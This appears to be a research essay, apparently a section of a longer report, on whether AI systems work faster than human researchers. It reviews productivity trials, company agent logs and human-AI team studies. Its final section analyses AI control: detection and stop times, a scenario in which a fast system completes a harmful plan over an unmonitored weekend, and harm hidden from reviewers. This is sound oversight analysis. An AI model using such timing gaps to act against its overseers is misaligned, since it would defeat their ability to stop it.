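In this model, L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well progress on one research task can replace progress on another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, people could take part in up to about 370 times as much research as before. If tasks could not replace one another at all, the limit would be 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. The higher figure assumes that people can leave the automated tasks and divide the remaining ones among themselves, so it would not apply to a series of decisions that one person had to make in order.

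To test his two conditions, Tadepalli compared each kind of improvement with the growth of research labour, which he put at 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.4-fold. Each ratio has to exceed 1:

- efficiency: 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07
- capability: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.92 means that AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. For capability, he started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon grew at a rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributed 46 per cent of that growth to better software. The 1.31 describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

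These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only capability improved fast enough in 37 per cent, only efficiency did in 7 per cent, and neither did in 7 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the combinations where this rate was in the slowest fifth, and in 85 per cent of those where it was in the fastest fifth. The combined estimates of this rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

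Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, the main obstacle in the interviews and in Whitfill and Wu's second version. It never reaches full automation, and it also omits systems that choose research directions better than any person, as well as serial speed. The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how quickly the AI system finishes it. If a company made each AI researcher 2.5 times as fast by giving it five times as many chips, efficiency would halve by Tadepalli's measure, even if the research finished sooner.

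## Experiments comparing people, AI tools and AI alone

To test the speed argument directly, experimenters would give the same research problem to people using an AI system and to that system working alone, then record how long each took and how good the result was. Very few experiments do this. Most compare people who have AI tools with people who don't, or AI systems with people working largely unaided. Experiments that include people alone, AI alone and teams of both usually measure accuracy but not time.

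Combining results from different experiments doesn't show how researchers with AI tools would compare with AI alone. For example, a tool might save programmers a fifth of their time on one kind of task, and an AI system might beat unaided researchers on another, but neither result compares researchers using the tool with the AI system.

### Programmers with and without AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

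The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Economics experts expected a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, a speed-up factor of 0.84. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, so people's own impressions are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up their work.

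Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The programmers were working on projects they already knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. AI had produced a 56 per cent speedup in an earlier experiment, but the task there was to write a very basic web server. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had kept tasks out of the study if they felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He had also left out large open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more.

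METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

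Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these figures. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only 2. If he was right, the trial missed tenfold speed-ups. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent using assumptions chosen to favour large gains.

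It was also hard to define the time spent on a task, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a programmer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for two hours, on a task she could have done herself in two hours. She works a sixth as long, so she can complete many more tasks in a week, but this one finishes 20 minutes later. If the next task depends on it, the project slows down. The speed argument depends on the difference between these two effects, and neither trial was designed to separate them.

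METR (2026) has since surveyed people, asking separately about speed and the value of their work. It considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Novices in biology

AI tools can speed up physical work only where knowing what to do is the slow part. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work out how to do a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily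 have missed a moderate benefit.

Language models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Of the people with access to them, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Because people worked on several tasks at once, the six days are only a rough measure of speed. In another task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong materials. People who used them placed their first orders sooner, but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows the hand movements.

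The trial had no group for AI alone because a language model cannot do physical lab work such as pipetting. An AGI would also need robots or people to do this work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes close to the comparison the argument needs because it uses computer-based tasks that AI can do alone. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code, with or without language models, and the paper compares their scores with those of the models alone and of human experts. Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, although it made no clear difference on one long virology test. Novices with AI often did about as well as the models alone or better, so putting an inexperienced person in charge didn't necessarily make the results worse. These scores measure accuracy rather than speed, and a novice who simply copied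 the model's answer would match its accuracy but take longer.

### AI systems against researchers

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, with automatic scoring and equal time limits. The agents did better under short time limits, but the experts did better under long ones because they kept finding improvements after the agents stalled. At that time, an AI system could be much faster than a person for the first few hours and still achieve less over a few days.

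More recent agents have gone well beyond that on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

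The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished code runs than the starting code. Anthropic doesn't report how long the model took, so the result doesn't show how much faster than a person the model worked. The figure also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The test does show that the model found improvements well beyond what a skilled person finds in a working day.

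Anthropic also gave two researchers and a group of agents the same AI safety problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Scores ran from zero, for doing no better than the weaker model, to 100 per cent, for doing as well as if the strong model had learned from correct answers. The researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Ten agents could complete 800 hours in a little over three days, while two people working an ordinary week put in about 80 hours. The agents' lead may therefore have come more from the amount of work they did in parallel than from the speed of any one agent. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

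*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the score. For seven of the ten behaviours, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but they had to come up with the idea themselves.

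On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they averaged 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not refine their ideas after submitting them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' final result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour, which favours lucky scores. A fair comparison would have let the researchers use the same agents to carry out and refine their ideas.

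Chen and colleagues tried part of that by comparing 30 new runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. However, the researchers supplied only the first idea, so the experiment didn't test how much they could have helped by looking at results and changing course.

The same numbers give a rough idea of how much of this research time was spent waiting for training. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, or 1.6 hours for each of the 150 methods, and training took about half an hour of that. If the agents had done everything else instantly but still tested methods one after another, they could have tested at most about three times as many. Some runs stopped early, which would make the limit lower still. The experiments in this research were also unusually short.

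### Open-ended research

All of these contests had an automatic score, so the agents could tell within minutes or hours whether an idea had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments.

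The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they didn't. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

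Both agents finished with time to spare and more than half of the money for running the model unspent, so slowness does not explain their results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed a different approach. Running them ten times faster would probably have produced the same papers sooner.

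Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They didn't test a researcher working with the agents, though both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. A person who told the agent on day one to go back to those hypotheses might have saved most of the week.

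Anthropic tested this kind of judgement separately by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and asking its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models could often have corrected researchers' mistakes, but they would also have steered researchers away from good decisions.

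### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how fast the agent works. An agent with a five-hour horizon might need ten minutes or ten hours for a task that takes a person five hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself. This mistake is common. For example, Anthropic's essay reports that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the 16 hours are how long the tasks would take a person.

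In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that when AI systems solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. This supports the claim that AI systems work fast, at least on self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. But this comparison covers only successful attempts, and half of all attempts fail on tasks at the horizon. Someone has to check which attempts failed, and the horizon doesn't include the time that takes.

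The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts, but the people it times know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so the times are probably too long. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range from no change to a 60 per cent reduction. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. A growing horizon shows that AI systems can take over longer pieces of work, but not how quickly they do it. To show that, METR would need to report the agents' running times alongside the people's.

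### Teams of people and AI

If a person with AI did better work than the AI alone, the extra quality might be worth a delay. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

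| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people working alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55, and the two together 69. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

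This suggests that if an AGI were better than its human partner at every part of the research, a person who insisted on the final say might make the work worse as well as slower. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and about 85 per cent of the measurements came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. On tasks in which people created something, which are closer to research, teams did slightly better than their better member working alone (g = +0.19). There were only 34 such measurements, and the true effect could be zero.

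Newer studies disagree. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents before companies deploy them, concludes from earlier studies that teams of people and AI still don't reliably beat their stronger member, and that much depends on the reviewer's expertise and how the two work together. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people guiding an agent through computer tasks got better results than the agent did alone. In one of these systems, tests with simulated users also took more steps, because the user and the agent had trouble communicating. Better but slower results are to be expected while people still know something the agent doesn't.

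### Chess

For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and chess engines could still beat engines playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and engines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines. Engines have since become far stronger than any person. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, adding a human partner made results worse when the AI was already better than the person.

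Correspondence chess shows what people can still contribute when they work with engines. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that results used to be decisive. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of plus 12, three points ahead of the field. The veteran won a North American tournament with plus 9 as late as 1996, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter much. The veteran now fears that engines will make correspondence chess irrelevant, and later other forms of the game.

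KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports on a seven-player final that ran from August 2022 to June 2026. The usual tie-breaking rules were not enough to separate the players, so the organisers had to add another. One close tournament is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if all the players had access to similar engines and added little of their own.

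Each player in that final had 12 games. At a minute per move, an engine could choose all its moves for 12 games of 50 moves in ten hours. The tournament took nearly four years, mostly because its rules give people time to think, and the organisers could shorten that time. An engine can also test every idea by calculating ahead, and the rules define a win. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves which experiments were worth running and whether the answer was good enough. A human partner could have helped most with those decisions.

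## Records from companies that use AI agents

Companies that use AI agents every day can record how long the agents run, how long they wait for a person and how much work they finish. These records cover far more work than the controlled trials. But the agents' users weren't chosen at random, and some of the most detailed figures come from companies that sell agents.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

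In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce. Two Anthropic economists wrote it with Nathan Wilmers of the MIT Sloan School of Management and Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They combined usage logs with calendars, surveys, hiring records and 17 interviews.

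By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as those employees. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Agents had first worked more hours than people in March, but according to a passage quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, that comparison also included agents that run on their own, so the March and August figures don't form a single trend.

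Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how Anthropic counted the hours. Anthropic assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. For agents, it added up the running time of each agent and any agents it started. This included time spent using tools but not waits longer than 30 minutes. If an agent starts four others and all five run at the same time for an hour, that counts as five agent hours. The ratio of agent hours to employee hours therefore measures how much agent activity goes on at once, which is closer to throughput than to serial speed. The ratio also depends on the assumed working week, so if employees really worked 60 hours, six to one would become four to one.

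How much an agent gets done in an hour also varies. It can spend the hour on an approach that fails, or on something a person would have done in five minutes. Counts of finished work are more informative, and Financial Express gives several for December 2025 to May 2026.

| Work per employee | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits per engineer | 5.1-fold |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1-fold |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1-fold |
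| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7-fold |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4-fold |
| Invoices processed per accounts employee | 1.4-fold |

A commit is a saved change to a program's code, and an engineer with an agent can make one without asking anybody. Closing a deal requires a customer to agree, and hiring requires a candidate to come to interviews. The smaller increases in deals and hires are what we would expect if other people's time limits the work. But the company was also growing quickly, so some of these numbers could have risen without AI.

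To isolate the effect of the agents, Wilmers and his co-authors compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not. The adopters' code output rose sharply, but they had chosen to adopt, and engineers with ambitious projects had more reason to do so. AI-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted, removed because of a bug or reversed. These checks can catch broken code but would miss working code that nobody needed.

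### Why agents wait

In employees' interactive sessions with Claude, the agent spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic had already described a company where models wrote most of the code. Agents had also been getting more independent. In an earlier study of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that Claude took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, up from about 10.

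People are the slow step in these sessions, because waiting for them takes up 80 per cent of the time. By Amdahl's law, if the agent ran 14 times faster, as GPT-5.6 Sol does on the fastest chips, a session would run only 1.23 times as fast. If people answered at once and the agent kept its present speed, it would run five times as fast.

But a session can sit idle while the work as a whole progresses well. Suppose an engineer has five sessions open and spends 12 minutes on each in turn, reading the result and writing the next instruction. If each agent works for 12 minutes, it then waits 48 minutes for its next instruction.

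| | One session | Five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time each agent waits | 50% | 80% |
| Rounds of work per hour, each project | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rounds of work per hour, in total | 2.5 | 5 |

In this invented example, opening four more sessions leaves the agents idle for a larger share of the time but doubles what the engineer gets done. Each project also takes 2.5 times as long, which matters if someone is waiting for a particular one. A high idle share can therefore be a sign of good use of people's time, and doesn't necessarily mean that they are holding the agents back.

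Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about how complex systems fail, pointed out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. He also highlighted one engineer's complaint that the agents are like children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. An engineer who can't tell which request is urgent will sometimes answer a trivial one first, delaying an important project unnecessarily. Better software could reduce such delays while leaving the engineer in charge. Some Anthropic employees have already set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

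### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and his co-authors also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. News reports differed on the result for non-technical staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put it at about half of the working week, and Diario TI put it at more than half. Hochstein and Financial Express give estimates for individual departments, which are more useful than either figure.

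| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

"More than half" is correct for three of the four non-technical departments, but not for marketing. The figure for engineers and researchers is much higher, exceeding the 168 hours in a week.

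The 424 hours come to about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens. One copy of Claude Opus 5 could write that in about 44 hours at the 53 tokens per second listed earlier. But at 19 agent hours per human hour, a researcher's agents would run for 760 hours in a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different groups of employees, but it suggests that the agents spend most of their running time on something other than writing text for people. They may be doing reasoning that isn't shown, running programs or waiting for tools. This is another reason to distrust agent hours as a measure of output.

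Engineers don't have to read all of the agents' output. They can run the tests and look only at what fails, or have one agent review another's work and read the review. Setting this up also takes time. The study calls such work meta-work, which includes writing instructions, building tracking systems, coordinating agents and checking what they produce. Meta-work grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 per cent.

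The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20 per cent in a year. Part of that increase comes from growth, since the company tripled in size, but meeting time also rose by 16 per cent among technical staff who manage nobody. People seem to spend more of their day deciding what to code now that agents do more of the coding.

### From lines of code to finished software

Anthropic is an unusual company, and its employees have every reason to like its product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers a much broader group, the programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares programmers who started using AI tools with similar programmers who had not. In the May 2026 version, which covered more than 100,000 people, commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once programmers also had agents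 they could talk to, and by 180 per cent once they had agents that work alone.

The September revision covers more than 500,000 programmers and puts the last figure higher, as Diario TI reports:

- commits rose by 240 per cent;
- the number of projects rose by 80 per cent;
- the number of published releases rose by 30 per cent.

For the newest tools, Quartz (2026) cites figures from the May version that show an even wider gap, with 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. MIT Sloan quotes a researcher who keeps hearing that developers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That can be consistent with the much smaller rise in releases, because a programmer who finishes a day's coding in ten minutes has sped up that step almost 50-fold, but the product may still come out at about the same time.

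Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks further along. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is very low. In the production function from the section on economic models, with AI effort in place of compute and equal weights on both, unlimited AI effort would then raise output by at most

(0.5)^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 26 per cent

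The equal weights are only an illustration, but the ceiling is very close to the observed rise in releases. That ceiling applies to people with tools, whereas an AGI could by definition also do the human part of the intellectual work, so this is some of the best evidence for the claim that people remain the slow step when their tools get faster.

A low count of releases is not conclusive, because it can have other causes. A team that releases once a month may put three times as much into each release. Programmers may also use AI for experiments and private tools they never meant to publish. And some of what delays a release, such as a trial period with real users, would delay an AGI too. Replacing the programmers with AGI would not give customers more time to use apps either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

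*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output and tracked the results. It covers 28 months, from before most of the developers used AI to when AI tools wrote most of their code. Their pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The company met its goal by that measure, but as the title indicates, reviewers became the constraint.

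Tracking the same developers over time avoids comparing enthusiasts with sceptics. But when management demands twice as much output, developers can also reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The effect on quality is also uncertain. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that AI-generated code leaves problems to fix later and weakens developers' understanding of their own programs. However, one controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

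Company logs can also show how much time an employee saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the estimated time with it. It estimates the time with AI from the messages people typed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This counts the person's time but not the agent's, so a large saving doesn't mean the project finished sooner.

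### How much AI research the models do

Software engineering is only part of AI research, and the laboratories have begun to measure the rest as well. Their figures are all self-reported. For example, The State of AI reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks in May 2026, up from around 26 per cent six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification and consist mostly of debugging. The success rate doesn't measure how long Claude took or how long people needed to find the failures.

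In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the exact number is not very reliable. The growth is probably real, since rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

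Even so, the effect on overall speed could be small. If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads and everything else went at the old pace, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Claude would have to lead at least half of the work before its share alone could double the pace. People also use Claude for the work they lead, so the true speed-up could be higher. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

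OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range.

How much those interventions slowed the work depends on when they came. An agent that stops to ask a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. the next day waits 15 hours for a reply that may have taken one minute to write. An AGI that didn't need the answer would have finished that night. But these were the successful tasks, and at least some presumably succeeded because someone stepped in. An agent that carried on without the answer might have spent the night on the wrong experiment.

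In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that an acceleration is under way and reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This is a fair objection to inferring an explosion from the amount of code that models write. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a model could finish the same tasks sooner without solving more of them. Naam's reading and Anthropic's index can also both be right, since they concern different companies, and OpenAI's results measure ability while the index measures how much work people hand over.

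### Would the agents do better without people?

Anthropic has kept increasing the number of technical staff it hires. It would have good reason to stop hiring researchers and engineers if they were only slowing the agents down. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on expertise in a particular field. This suggests that the company considers human judgement scarce and worth waiting for, at least with the agents it had in the first half of 2026. It also fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents without human guidance finished their two research papers early and reviewers rejected both.

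The logs cannot settle the question, because they record how long an agent waited for an answer but not how useful the answer was. Some replies only approve what the agent was about to do, while others prevent a week of useless work. A company could find out how common each kind is by letting randomly chosen agents continue on their best guess whenever a person took more than ten minutes to reply. It could then compare their projects with those of agents that waited, looking at when each project finished and how much of the result people were still using a few months later.

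## Whether a speed gap becomes a control problem

The last step of the speed argument is the claim that people couldn't correct an AGI in time. It applies to systems that don't wait for a person's answer or that can do serious damage between checks.

### Detecting and stopping in time

People keep control of an AI system if they can stop it before it causes harm that they cannot undo. This gives a simple test:

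t_notice + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

After the system starts on the harmful course, people need t_notice to see that something is wrong, then t_decide to choose a response and t_act to carry it out. The harm becomes irreversible t_harm after the system starts. All four are wall-clock times.

Machine speed shortens only t_harm, and only part of that. If the harm takes C hours of thinking at human speed and W hours of waiting for things the system cannot hurry, a system that thinks s times as fast as a person needs

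t_harm = W + C/s

Suppose an office empties at 6 p.m. on Friday and fills again at 6 a.m. on Monday. In those 60 hours, a system running at 50 times human speed can do 3,000 hours of thinking, which would take a person working 40 hours a week 75 weeks. Suppose also that a harmful plan takes 1,000 hours of thinking, or 20 hours for this system. People need two hours to respond after they return to work or an alarm calls them.

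| Arrangement | Harm is complete | People can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks until Monday | Saturday, 2 p.m. | Monday, 8 a.m. |
| The same, but the plan includes a five-day wait | Thursday, 2 p.m. | Monday, 8 a.m. |
| An alarm calls someone after five hours | Saturday, 2 p.m. | Saturday, 1 a.m. |
| The last step needs a person's approval | After approval | Before approval |

People lose control only in the first row, although the system thinks equally fast in all four. The assumed factor of 50 is also much larger than the speed-ups measured on whole tasks.

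The test assumes that people recognise the harm when they see it. If they don't, because the plan is too clever or too well hidden, t_notice has no limit, and slowing the system down would not help much. Speed does make the system's activity harder to review, though. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined outsiders who record a sped-up society of software minds and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. At 50 times human speed, one day's record takes 50 days to replay, so a lone reviewer's backlog would grow by 49 days of viewing each day. Reviewers can sample the record, but then they may miss the harmful part.

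### Speed and intelligence

Some critics think the argument overrates speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapted Vinge's dog example, writing that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had called it a mistake to treat processing power as "pixie dust". Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that faster processing could replace them.

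Hutter likewise distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If someone sped up a simulated society and its surroundings at the same rate, its members would notice only that the world outside seemed to have slowed down.

All of this is true, but the speed argument assumes a machine that is as able as a skilled person and also much faster. Walsh was arguing against runaway self-improvement, and he expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. A fairer comparison than the dog is two equally good lawyers, one of whom has almost a year to prepare for every week the other has. The one with more time will usually win.

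But her advantage has a limit, which Hutter's analysis helps to explain. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings stay the same, it has more time to think about each observation but gets no more observations. The lawyer with a year has the same documents as her opponent, and after the fifth reading she learns little from them. A fast AGI would therefore have the largest advantage over its overseers when it already has the information it needs or can get it from quick tests, as it often can with software.

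The dog example is also misleading because a system can do harm without much intelligence. The programs behind the stock-market crash described below had no general intelligence. They acted faster than the people in charge could respond because those people had given them authority to trade.

### Pauses and limits

People decide how fast an AI system runs, and companies already sell the same model at several speeds. At 5 times human speed instead of 50, the system in the example would do 12.5 days of thinking over the weekend instead of four months. Companies can also limit what a system may do, pause it or switch it off.

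Stock exchanges have used trading pauses against fast machines for years. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in a joint report.

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price followed the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed for 9 per cent of recent trading volume and ignored the price.
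2. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them back and forth to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
3. By 2:45:27 the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.
4. One second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

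The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was going wrong. It worked because the exchange had decided beforehand what should trigger it, so t_decide was zero on the day, and because it gave buyers time to return.

But the pause covered only that one contract. Many shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so some of the harm was reversible even though nobody had prevented it. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares.

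Smaller events of this kind are common. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson et al., 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. The paper notes that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in danger. No trader could have noticed one of these events, understood it and stepped in before it ended, so any protection had to be in place beforehand.

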